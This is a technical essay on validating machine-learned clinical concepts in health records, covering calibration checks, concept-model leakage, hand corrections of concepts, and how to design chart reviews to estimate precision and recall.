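The team devised a calibration check that required no review of patient charts, and it showed that the first model was poor. They divided the unlabeled patients into bands by predicted probability and estimated the number of cases in each band in two ways. One estimate came from the model's probabilities. The other spread the estimated total of hidden cases over the bands in the same proportions as the known positives. In the first model's band from 0.7 to 0.8, the two estimates were 43 and 69 cases. In the final model's top band, above 0.9, they were 98 and 99.

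The researchers then used the formula above to estimate precision among the unlabeled patients, and a clinician reviewed the charts of those the model had marked. They did this for the original anchor and for a wider one that identified 34 more patients.

| Known positives | Threshold | Estimated precision (standard error) | Precision on chart review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.2 | 65% (10 points) | 74% |
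| 101 | 0.5 | 83% (5 points) | 80% |
| 135 | 0.2 | 63% (11 points) | 74% |
| 135 | 0.5 | 82% (8 points) | 77% |

Every estimate is within about one standard error of the chart result, which is good evidence that the formula can work on real records. But primary aldosteronism was a favourable case, because the final model was mostly finding patients whose doctors had already written the diagnosis down. Its estimated AUC was 0.99, and its largest weight was on how often the notes mentioned "hyperaldo". The charts also can't confirm the estimated recall of 79% at a threshold of 0.5, because the clinician reviewed only patients whom the models or one of two simple rules had flagged. Zhang's team adds that the anchor selects candidates for surgery, so the estimated prevalence applies to similarly severe disease, not to all primary aldosteronism.

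The obesity classifier, whose best covariate was sleep apnea, is more like the first model than the final one. For a concept like obesity, taking the prevalence from an outside survey is safer than estimating it from the same weak covariates. Zhang's check can also use an outside figure.

No version of the check can be relied on to detect selective coding, as one of the team's own simulations shows. Half of the simulated patients had a δ of 0.8 and the other half a δ of 0.2, but the model assumed a single value. It raised the weight of one covariate, apparently the one that separated the two halves, from 2.4 to 4.8. The estimated recall was 79%, but the model found only 52% of the unlabeled cases. The calibration check still looked fine, with 59 and 57 cases in the top band. It could hardly have revealed the problem, because it assumes that hidden cases resemble known ones, and in this simulation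 they did not.

A prevalence estimate from an outside source would have exposed the overstated recall in this simulation. The model estimated prevalence at 8% when it was 10%, which hid the overstatement. With the correct prevalence, the estimated precision among unlabeled patients would have been about 120%, which is impossible. The same calculation gives 76% for the obesity classifier, which is possible but doesn't rule out the same problem. If its recall were overstated in the same proportion as in the simulation, it would find only 40% of obese patients without a code, and half of its new positives would be wrong. Coding rates differed by a factor of four in the simulation, and by a factor of about three between the heaviest patients and those just over the obesity threshold in the 2014 data.

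## Whether better prediction shows that a concept is right

The number of patients a classifier marks cannot show whether its "obesity" column represents obesity. Zhou and colleagues also found that their learned concepts predicted severe COVID-19 better than the anchors alone did. However, a wrong concept can produce the same improvement, so better prediction does not show that the concepts are right.

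### The risk models in the COVID-19 study

The model is a Cox model, a standard tool for predicting the time until an event. It starts from a baseline rate of becoming severely ill and multiplies it by e^β, the hazard ratio, for every unit of a covariate with coefficient β. If diabetes has a hazard ratio of 2, a patient with diabetes becomes severely ill at twice the rate of an otherwise identical patient without it. A penalty on the coefficients removes covariates that add little to the prediction.

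The main measure of success was concordance, the proportion of patient pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who becomes severely ill sooner. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Inputs to the risk model | All patients | Inpatients | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 0.844 | 0.665 | 0.756 |
| Learned concepts only | 0.858 | 0.699 | 0.798 |
| All 139 covariates | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.880 |
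| All covariates and learned concepts | 0.872 | 0.715 | 0.879 |

The learned concepts predicted better than the anchors in every column. Adding them to the full set of covariates did not improve prediction, as expected, because the classifiers compute the concepts from those same covariates. The improvement over the anchors therefore comes from other covariates, which enter the risk model through the learned concepts. Concordance would rise whether a covariate such as sleep apnea reveals uncoded obesity or predicts severe COVID-19 independently of obesity.

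The hazard ratios suggest that some concepts stood in for other things. In the model with concepts alone, shortness of breath had a hazard ratio of 2.31. One covariate behind that concept is dexamethasone, which doctors give to hospitalized patients. When the model could also use all the covariates, dexamethasone had its own hazard ratio of 1.54, and shortness of breath fell to 1.72. Old age fell from 2.54 to 1.34 and inpatient status from 7.23 to 2.31. Obesity, at 1.22 in the concept-only model, dropped out, but it could still be harmful because the penalty removes weak predictors. These changes show that a concept's coefficient depends heavily on which other variables the model can use.

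### The results in later seasons

Zhou and colleagues also retrained their models at the end of each three-month season and tested them on later seasons. They concluded that models with learned concepts might be more resilient over time. The table compares the concept-only model with the model that used all covariates.

| Trained up to the end of | Last training season: all covariates | Last training season: concepts | Fall 2021: all covariates | Fall 2021: concepts |
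|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 0.842 | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.830 |
| Summer 2020 | 0.713 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.822 |
| Fall 2020 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.831 |
| Winter 2020–21 | 0.749 | 0.854 | 0.718 | 0.834 |
| Spring 2021 | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Summer 2021 | 0.859 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.833 |

The concepts have their largest leads over the all-covariates model in the versions trained up to summer 2020 and winter 2020–21. In both cases the all-covariates model was already poor in its last training season, so the passage of time can't explain the leads. The penalty was set to keep about ten covariates, and the selection may have gone badly. In the 18 comparisons on later seasons across the other versions, including one trained up to fall 2021, the concepts predicted better in 7, worse in 10 and equally well in 1.

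The concept models were steadier because none of them collapsed, but they were not generally better in later seasons. Steadiness over time, like steadiness across hospitals, doesn't show that a learned concept represents the clinical concept it is named after.

### Why a wrong concept can predict better than a right one

Of the 1,000 invented patients in the sleep apnea example, 60 have obesity and sleep apnea, 270 have only obesity, 40 have only sleep apnea, and 630 have neither. Suppose sleep apnea raises the chance of severe COVID-19 from 10% to 30% and weight makes no difference. A researcher has two columns headed "obesity", one that is correct and one that actually detects sleep apnea.

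| What the column contains | Patients it gets wrong | Risk if marked | Risk if not marked | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 0 | 13.6% | 11.2% | 0.53 |
| Sleep apnea | 310 | 30% | 10% | 0.59 |

The column that is wrong about 310 patients predicts better. A researcher who chose between the columns by concordance would pick it and report that obesity triples the risk, although weight has no effect in this example.

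Something similar seems to have happened with fever and cough. In the concept-only model, fever had a hazard ratio of 0.82 and cough 0.58, as if both symptoms protected patients. The paper attributes this to better recording of both symptoms in outpatients, which makes a high fever score partly a sign that the patient was well enough to stay out of hospital. The model had separate concepts for inpatients and outpatients, but these evidently did not capture all of that information.

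A coefficient can also mislead when the concept is faithful but its probabilities are on the wrong scale. A Cox model uses only the product β × p, where p is the concept's probability. If every p is 2.2 times too high, as the usual estimate of δ made it in an earlier example, a β that is 2.2 times smaller gives identical predictions. A true hazard ratio of 1.55 would then appear as 1.22, with no change in concordance. (In practice the match is only approximate, because known positives keep a probability of 1.)

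### Leakage and how to measure it

Zhou's concept-only model has the form of a concept bottleneck model, in which one part predicts the concepts from the input and another predicts the outcome from the concepts. Researchers have studied such models mostly on images, where they can get true values for the concepts. Their term for the problem with fever is "leakage", which means that a predicted concept carries information that the true concept doesn't.

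The formal definition uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are unrelated. Let C_i be the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i the model's prediction of it, C_j another concept, and Y the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

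inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

In the invented example, the sleep apnea column carries 0.019 bits of information about severe COVID-19, about 20 times the 0.0009 bits that true obesity carries, which is task leakage. Inter-concept leakage occurs when, for example, a fever score carries more information about whether a patient is an outpatient than a real fever would.

Zhou and colleagues trained each classifier on its anchor without using the outcome. This removes one source of leakage, but information about the outcome can still enter through proxies and selective recording. They also gave the risk model each concept's probability, whereas Halpern's procedure drew a random yes or no from that probability. They used the probability because it contains finer detail, but some of that detail may be unrelated to the concept.

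Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how researchers train these models. Training rewards a model for including everything about a concept in its part of the representation, but doesn't penalize it for including anything else. To measure the excess, they pick a fact N that is not on the concept list, such as the color of the floor in a picture. They train one classifier to predict N from the true concepts C, and another to predict it from C together with the model's internal concept representation Z. Their uncertainty reduction ratio is

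(H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)) / H(N)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about N. A ratio of 0% means that Z adds nothing about N to what the true concepts reveal.

The authors then added a penalty on the excess information. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with their strictest version.

| Images | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, strictest | Outcome accuracy, ordinary | Outcome accuracy, strictest |
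|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (drawn shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the two simplest datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary models predicted every concept with 100% accuracy, so a check of the concepts alone would have found nothing wrong. But they also named nearly every shape correctly, and the true concepts don't contain enough information to do that. With the leakage removed, accuracy in naming shapes fell to between 25% and 30%. On the photographs of birds and animals, leakage was much smaller, and the penalty removed only part of it.

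Calculating this ratio requires the true concept values, which the COVID-19 study lacked.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A model can leak even when its concepts are accurate, as on Shapes3D, and its concepts can be inaccurate without any leakage. For example, an "obesity" column that marks patients at random carries no extra information. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats faithfulness as separate from leakage. The paper defines a faithful concept predictor as one that predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the data where people will use it.

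They first showed that the accuracy of a model's final prediction reveals little about whether its concepts are right. They replaced the concepts in an image network with random weighted sums of the network's internal values. As they added more sums, accuracy approached that of the original network, and models with properly named concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. This happens because the last part of the model can recover the original values from enough different sums, much as we can solve for unknowns with enough equations.

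The team then used artificial pictures of objects with known shapes, colors and textures. They trained concept predictors in several ways and tested each predictor with two final classifiers, one that learned its own weights and one that applied the true rule linking concepts to classes.

| How the concept predictor learned | Concept accuracy | Learned final classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
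| Correct labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from an automatic object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every learned classifier was perfectly accurate because it could compensate for whatever the concepts contained. Accuracy fell as low as 4% with the true rule, which could not compensate, compared with about 3% for guessing.

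Random label errors did almost no harm because they cancel out over many examples, but the detector's mistakes followed a pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeler that reports a boat whenever it detects water, so that the concept "boat" comes to represent water. Obesity is coded selectively, so the errors in its labels also follow a pattern and don't cancel out.

### Correcting a concept by hand

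Concept bottleneck models are attractive partly because a clinician can correct them. In an intervention, the clinician replaces a predicted concept with its true value, and the model predicts the outcome again. If the concept has its ordinary meaning in the model, the new prediction should usually be better.

We can use Zhou and colleagues' hazard ratios to calculate how correcting the classifier's output would change the predicted rate of severe illness, although the study did not test such interventions. Suppose the classifier gives an inpatient a fever probability of 0.4, and a nurse who knows that the patient has a fever changes it to 1. The predicted rate falls by 11%, since 0.82^0.6 is 0.89. Correcting a missed cough from 0 to 1 cuts the predicted rate by 42%. Few doctors would expect the predicted rate to fall in either case.

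An intervention can make predictions worse for several reasons. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can distinguish them. Its models sort pictures of invented robots into two types using physical features such as foot shape. The researchers wrote the sorting rule, so they know which features matter. An ordinary network without concepts sorted 88% of the pictures correctly.

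| Concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting all uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The ones in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| The ones annotators would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, labeled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

In the last two rows, giving each model the correct concept values made it much less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own concept probabilities to 0 or 1 and gave them back to it. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, even though rounding changed none of the model's yes-or-no answers. The models had been relying on details of the probabilities that are lost when a concept is set to 0 or 1.

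The annotators' list left out some types of feet, and 40% of the test robots had one of these. Even after every correction, the model was right about 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list. The improvement also depends on the person or program making the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

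Zhou's team could run the rounding test without new labels, by rounding each concept's probability and recalculating concordance. A drop in concordance would suggest leakage but not prove it, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. For example, a patient with a 95% chance of diabetes is at higher risk than one with a 55% chance, but both probabilities round to 1.

A researcher could force the fever coefficient to be positive so that the model looks sensible, but this could make correcting the model's concepts less useful. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues forbade a negative weight on knees. A practitioner might plausibly choose this constraint, although the true weight was negative. The constraint made the model more accurate before corrections, because its knee detector was no better than chance. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1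 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been too quick to condemn leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts can't be accurate when the list lacks something important. In one experiment, models had to identify bird species from photographs with a list of only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage got 47.6% right, while one with 500 extra unnamed channels that could carry any information from the photograph got 73.3% right.

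The leaky model also predicted the named concepts about as accurately as the strict model, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939, and it improved more when the researcher corrected those concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the leaky model's five largest weights were also among the strict model's five largest. The average was 4.45 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting points.

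Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the concept list lacks (sufficiency), and the information about each concept must be in the part of the model that an intervention changes (localisation). To encourage this, training penalised wrong predictions made after all the concepts were set to their true values. Without that penalty, only 2.01 of the top five weights matched, and several leaky models barely improved when concepts were corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leakage can encourage shortcuts that fail in new settings, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

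Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions are not enough. They prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the sufficiency condition, yet correcting a concept can still make its predictions worse by any amount. The final part of the model may have learned to work with the concept predictor's mistakes, so correcting one can create a combination of concept values that it handles badly.

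The authors also point out that a busy clinician will correct only a few concepts. They trained models on bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, predictions were better on average once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. A new penalty on every harmful step reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was usually small, and was more common when the concept list left out more of what mattered.

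The defence of leakage applies best to models that keep the extra information in separate channels, so readers can see that the named concepts are not the whole explanation. Zhou's concept-only model has no such channels, so any extra information must be encoded in concepts with names like "fever". Zhou's model with both concepts and raw covariates is closer to what Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. It had higher concordance than the concept-only model, and fever and cough dropped out of it.

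### Concept-based models and explanations in medicine

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, used concepts to explain a network they had already trained to predict whether intensive care patients would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. For each concept, they chose patients with it and matched patients without it, then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by the network's internal values. This gave them a direction inside the network that represented the concept. They could then calculate whether a small step in that direction would change the predicted risk.

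Mincu and colleagues used 18 antimicrobial drugs to represent bacterial infection, which was itself a stand-in for sepsis. The classifier separated the groups with 61% to 65% accuracy, and the direction influenced the predicted risk. It is unclear whether the direction represents infection, a doctor's suspicion of infection, or the drugs themselves, since some antibiotics can damage the kidneys. Mincu and colleagues warn that a missed confounder can produce a convincing concept, and that users may keep adjusting the method until the concept they expect appears. They also found no direction for the patient's sex, but caution that the network might still use it.

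Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist decide in advance which findings each disease can cause. Their model covers 11 findings and six diagnostic labels. If disease j produces finding k with probability η_jk, and the finding appears for other reasons with probability λ_k, then

p(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) × the product of (1 − η_jk) over the diseases present

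For example, suppose pneumonia causes opacities (cloudy areas in the lungs) with probability 0.3, heart failure causes them with probability 0.2, and λ, the probability that something else causes them, is 0.05. A patient with both diseases has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 47%. The model then uses the patient's findings to calculate the probability of each disease.

The model had an average AUC of 0.797 with the radiologist's constraints and 0.763 when it learned all the links from data. Some of the learned links made no clinical sense, such as a weight of 0.46 for a collapsed lung causing an "unremarkable" X-ray. In this case, the more plausible version also predicted better. But the same program detected the findings for both versions, with an average AUC of 0.801. The comparison therefore shows that the radiologist's links were better, but not that the findings were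 right. The researchers also extracted the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, so a mistake in a report could affect both.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, reverse the usual order: they find the concepts first and name them afterwards. Their system starts from the numerical summaries that large pretrained models make of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. It rewrites each summary as a long list of features, only a few of which are active in any one patient. From 4,285 features, the team kept the 397 that significantly predicted at least one of 141 later diseases, and interpreted them as clinical concepts. Of the 4,463 significant associations between these features and later disease, 69.3% held up in other patients from the same site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, the team could test only the associations from scans and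 reports, and 54.7% of those held up.

The predictions replicated at impressive rates, but that doesn't show that the features are named correctly. One feature, interpreted as liver cirrhosis and swollen veins, predicted primary liver cancer in all four groups of patients, with odds ratios from 1.64 to 2.55. A feature that instead marked patients whose doctors were already monitoring their livers closely could also predict this cancer at every hospital. Holland and colleagues assess the interpretations separately and report that these also held up at other sites. They also found that radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the high-risk imaging concepts. The system may have detected something that radiologists leave out, or some of the names may be wrong, and a strong association with later disease is compatible with either explanation.

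## What manual chart review can establish

In a chart review, someone reads a patient's full record and decides whether the concept applies to the patient. The counts that Zhou and colleagues published are compatible with either about 76% or about 50% of the obesity classifier's 2,157 new positives being obese. Even a small review could help settle which it is. A reviewer who read the charts of 50 new positives would confirm about 38 as obese if the rate were 76%, and about 25 if it were 50%.

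### How a review works

The team starts by writing down what counts as a case. For obesity, this might be a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more at the last measurement before the COVID-19 test, taken no more than a year earlier. The definition also has to cover patients whose BMI can be misleading, such as pregnant women and people with fluid retention from heart failure. It should also exclude some kinds of evidence. Reviewers who accept an obesity code as proof will automatically confirm every known positive, and those who treat sleep apnea as a strong sign of obesity will agree with the classifier because they are using the same shortcut.

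Two people then read the same charts separately. In *Electronic Health Record–Based Phenotyping for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Wang, Miller-Fleming and colleagues (2026) gave their reviewers the standard psychiatric criteria, rules for grading evidence, and an initial set of 25 charts. A psychiatrist and a psychiatric nurse practitioner settled disagreements and gave feedback. The reviewers could work alone only once they agreed on more than 90% of charts. Reviewers need not be senior doctors. In *Validity of diagnostic codes used to ascertain maternal injuries during pregnancy*, an obstetrics resident trained a medical student and a public health student to review the charts.

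Reviewers shouldn't know the classifier's decision, because it could sway them in doubtful cases. In *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record* (Liu, Bustamante and colleagues, 2021), reviewers therefore read marked and unmarked charts in random order.

Reviewers also need an "undetermined" option. *Using Electronic Health Records to Enhance Lyme Disease Surveillance* gives them five possible answers, including "insufficient information". Without such an option, patients with no useful evidence usually end up among the negatives. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026) counted them as negative in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*.

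### Which charts to read

| Whose charts the reviewers read | What they can estimate |
|---|---|
| Known positives | How often the anchor is right |
| New positives | Precision among the patients whom the classifier added |
| Patients with neither the anchor nor a mark | How many patients the classifier missed, which recall depends on |

Kang and colleagues used chart review to test codes that could serve as anchors. For each of 23 conditions, they read the charts of 20 patients with at least one code for it. On average, 90% of these patients had the condition, but for hyperthyroidism only 63% did. Doctors often entered a code for osteoporosis or an aortic aneurysm when they ordered a test, before they knew the result, because the software requires a diagnosis with every order.

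Requiring two codes raised the average to 94% but excluded 38% of patients. That could suit an anchor, which doesn't have to identify many patients, although patients with repeated codes may be sicker and less like the uncoded ones. Twenty charts are also so few that if reviewers confirm 19, the true share could be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

Many teams read only the charts of patients the classifier flagged, because most cases are there. Of the 20 gender-inference algorithms that Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed, 11 had only an estimate of precision and two had no validation. Seven studies validated more fully, but two of them drew charts only from records that contained relevant keywords, so they could not find patients whose records lacked those words.

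An algorithm can have high precision and still miss half the cases. In *UK phenomics platform for developing and validating electronic health record phenotypes*, two clinicians who had not seen the diagnosis codes read the records of 283 hospital episodes to look for bleeding. The codes had a precision of 88% but a recall of 48%. If the clinicians had read only the episodes coded as bleeding, they could have measured the precision but not the recall.

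A team that reads only the charts an algorithm marked will never find a patient it missed, so any recall the team calculates is 100%. Reading equal numbers of marked and unmarked charts reduces this error, which statisticians call verification bias, but doesn't remove it. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,100 patients, of whom an algorithm marks 100. Reviewers read 50 marked and 50 unmarked charts and find the disease in 49 of the marked patients and 3 of the unmarked ones. Recall appears to be 49 / 52, or 94%. But each marked chart they read represents 2 patients and each unmarked chart represents 20, so the algorithm found 98 patients with the disease and missed 60, which makes its recall 98 / 158, or 62%.

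Bhasin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected recall, which looks far too narrow. Three cases in 50 charts are compatible with a true share of 2% to 16%, which would put recall between 38% and 82%.

Verification bias also seems to affect Kang's estimate that the codes had a recall above 80% for every condition. For colon polyps, 39,470 of 780,873 patients had a code, and reviewers found polyps in 13% of the charts they checked that had no such code. If that share held for everyone without the code, about 96,000 patients would have uncoded polyps and recall would be 29%. The true recall may be higher, because those charts came from patients with codes for other conditions on the list, who were probably sicker than average.

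### A review of the obesity classifier

The test set in the COVID-19 study contained 433 patients with an obesity code, 2,157 new positives, and about 6,785 patients with neither a code nor a mark. Suppose reviewers read 150 charts and got the following invented results.

| | Patients | Charts read | Obese | Share obese (95% interval) | Estimated number obese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New positives | 2,157 | 50 | 40 | 80% (67% to 89%) | 1,726 |
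| No code and no mark | 6,785 | 100 | 15 | 15% (9% to 23%) | 1,018 |

Precision among the new positives is 80%. For recall, we add the coded patients, of whom the classifier recovered 264:

recall = (264 + 1,726) / (433 + 1,726 + 1,018) = 63%

Uncertainty about the unmarked patients alone gives a range of 53% to 71%, and uncertainty about the new positives widens it only slightly, so any extra charts should come from unmarked patients. If reviewers read 400 of those and found the same 15%, the range would shrink to between 58% and 67%.

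The review also tests the random-labeling assumption. In these invented results, the classifier finds 63% of obese patients without a code (1,726 of 2,744) and 61% of those with one, as expected under that assumption. If reviewers had instead confirmed 25 of the 50 new positives and found 24 of the 100 unmarked patients to be obese, recall among uncoded patients would be 40%, and the 61% measured on coded patients would overstate it.

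These calculations assume the 433 codes are correct. A full review would also check some of them. If reviewers confirmed 48 of 50, between 87% and 99% of the codes would be right.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for deciding in advance how many charts to read. If a team expects a share p and wants a margin of error d, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

charts from each group. A team that expects to confirm 95% of marked patients, and wants to rule out a true value below 90%, needs 73.

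### Why rare concepts need more charts

Liu's team tested an algorithm that identifies normal colonoscopies in the health system for American veterans. It marked 44.9% of the patients. Reviewers confirmed 97 of 100 marked charts and found that 3 of 100 unmarked ones were also normal. If m is the share of patients marked and f is the share of unmarked patients who have the concept, then

recall = precision × m / (precision × m + f × (1 − m))

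which gives 96%. Now suppose a classifier for a rare disease marks only 2% of patients and the reviewers get exactly the same results. Its recall would be 40%, because 3% of the unmarked patients is more people than the classifier marked in total.

For a rare disease, reviewers will often find no missed cases, even though the classifier may have missed many. Suppose a classifier marks 200 of 10,000 patients, and 150 of them have the disease. Reviewers read 100 unmarked charts and find no cases. The share of unmarked patients with the disease could be as high as 3.7%, or 363 patients, and recall could be as low as 29%. Reviewers would need to read 1,000 unmarked charts without finding a case to conclude that recall is at least 80%.

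Reviewing charts drawn at random from all patients gives an imprecise estimate of recall when the disease is rare. Bhasin's team calculates that for a disease with a prevalence of 2%, 500 random charts will contain about 10 cases. If the algorithm found 9 of those 10, its recall could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%.

Stratified sampling, which divides patients into groups and draws charts from each, makes better use of the reviewers' time. In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose the classifier missed 50 cases, and 40 of these are among 500 unmarked patients with a weak sign of the disease, such as a related drug. Reviewers who read 300 unmarked charts at random would find one or two of the missed cases. If they instead read 200 charts from the 500 patients and 100 from the other 9,300 unmarked patients, they would find about 16. To correct for the uneven sampling, the team counts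 each chart from the first group as 2.5 patients and each chart from the second as 93.

However, finding no cases in 100 charts doesn't rule out more than 300 missed patients among the 9,300. The method works well only if the disease nearly always leaves some sign in the record. When nobody knows which signs matter, *Unsupervised Coverage Sampling to Enhance Clinical Chart Review Coverage* proposes using a program to cluster similar patients and drawing charts from every cluster.

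### Correct marks for the wrong reason

Confirming that a marked patient is obese doesn't show that the classifier relied on evidence of obesity. Even if the estimates of 80% precision and 63% recall are exactly right, the uncoded patients could divide as follows.

| Uncoded patients | Number | Marked | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity and sleep apnea | 580 | 560 | 97% |
| Sleep apnea without obesity | 320 | 240 | 75% |
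| Obesity without sleep apnea | 2,164 | 1,166 | 54% |
| Neither | 5,878 | 191 | 3% |

This classifier is more likely to mark a patient who has sleep apnea without obesity than one who has obesity without sleep apnea. It responds to obesity, but it relies too heavily on the sleep apnea proxy to count as faithful.

The 150 charts in the design above would barely reveal this. Only 100 of the 6,785 unmarked patients have sleep apnea, so 100 charts drawn at random from the unmarked patients would include one or two of them. That is too few to show how often the classifier leaves such patients unmarked. The team should draw charts separately from four groups: marked and unmarked patients with sleep apnea, and marked and unmarked patients without it. It can form these groups before anyone knows who is obese.

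*Validation of Algorithms Used to Identify Red Blood Cell Transfusion Related Admissions* tested an algorithm that looked for hospital admissions with both anemia and a blood transfusion. The researchers also sampled charts from admissions with anemia but no recorded transfusion, with a transfusion but no recorded anemia, and with neither. Reviewing the charts with only one of the two could show whether a transfusion or a laboratory result had gone unrecorded.

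Reading only the charts where the mark and the proxy disagree would be a mistake. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, warns that rechecking only conflicting results biases the estimates. In the example, reviewers would skip the charts of the 800 marked patients with sleep apnea and miss the 240 who are not obese.

### When the chart lacks the answer

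A patient who came only for a COVID-19 swab may have no recorded weight. Suppose that of the 100 charts without a code or a mark, 15 show obesity, 60 show its absence, and 25 contain no usable measurement. The classifier's recall is 63% if the team counts those 25 patients as not obese, 57% if it leaves them out, and 41% if it counts them all as obese. That range is wider than the one due to sampling. Leaving them out is the usual compromise, but it assumes that obesity is as common among patients without a usable measurement as among the others.

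Reading the chart often adds little to the extracted data. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) describe a chart review of 100 patients whose extracted data lacked 413 measurements. The reviewers could infer a missing value from a related diagnosis, such as diabetes for a missing blood sugar result, but they recovered only 45 values. The researchers call such reviews "alloyed" (imperfect) gold standards. Obesity is easier to establish, at least among people who visit a clinic regularly, since none of these 100 patients lacked a body mass index.

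A more serious problem arises when the codes and the notes miss the same cases. In Kang's data, only 0.68% of women had a code for premenstrual syndrome, although pooled studies put its prevalence at about 50%. When reviewers read the charts of women without the code, they found the condition in 2%. Both the code and the note depend on a doctor asking about symptoms and writing down the answer. Reading more charts would make the 2% estimate more precise, but it would not reveal the cases that doctors never recorded.

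A chart reviewer may miss the same undiagnosed patients as a classifier that relies on clinicians' actions, so the review will tend to overstate the classifier's recall.

Some diagnoses require a physical examination. For hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder that makes joints unusually loose, a clinician has to examine the joints. Reviewers in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* therefore judge only whether the record justifies an examination. The classifier's precision will be the share of flagged patients who should be examined, which could be much higher than the share who have the syndrome.

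Researchers can sometimes check an algorithm for gender against patients' own statements instead of charts. Gronsbell and colleagues list two algorithms from the veterans' health system. One had a precision of 83% when checked against charts, and the other had a precision of 48% when checked against veterans' own statements. The two algorithms used different data, and some veterans may not have wanted to disclose their gender, so errors in the charts explain at most part of the gap.

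### When reviewers disagree

In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* (2023), Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues had pairs of clinicians read 20 charts for each of four conditions. An existing algorithm had marked all the patients whose charts they read as cases.

| Condition | Charts on which both clinicians agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Acute appendicitis | 95% | 0.86 |
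| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 80% | 0.60 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 70% | 0.40 |
| End-stage renal disease | 60% | −0.1 |
| All four | 76% | 0.45 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For end-stage renal disease, the two clinicians agreed on 60% of charts, slightly less than the 64% or so expected if each had given the same share of "yes" and "no" answers at random.

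Some of the disagreement came from the length of the records. An asthma diagnosis from ten years earlier could cast doubt on a recent diagnosis of COPD, but a reviewer had to go through dozens of notes to find it. Reviewers also interpreted conflicting test results differently, and they had no fully specified protocol. Kang's team wrote a protocol for each condition and reached an average kappa of 0.96. Wang's reviewers also had written criteria, and their kappas ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. Clear rules probably help, but these studies covered different conditions, and some conditions are easier to recognise than others.

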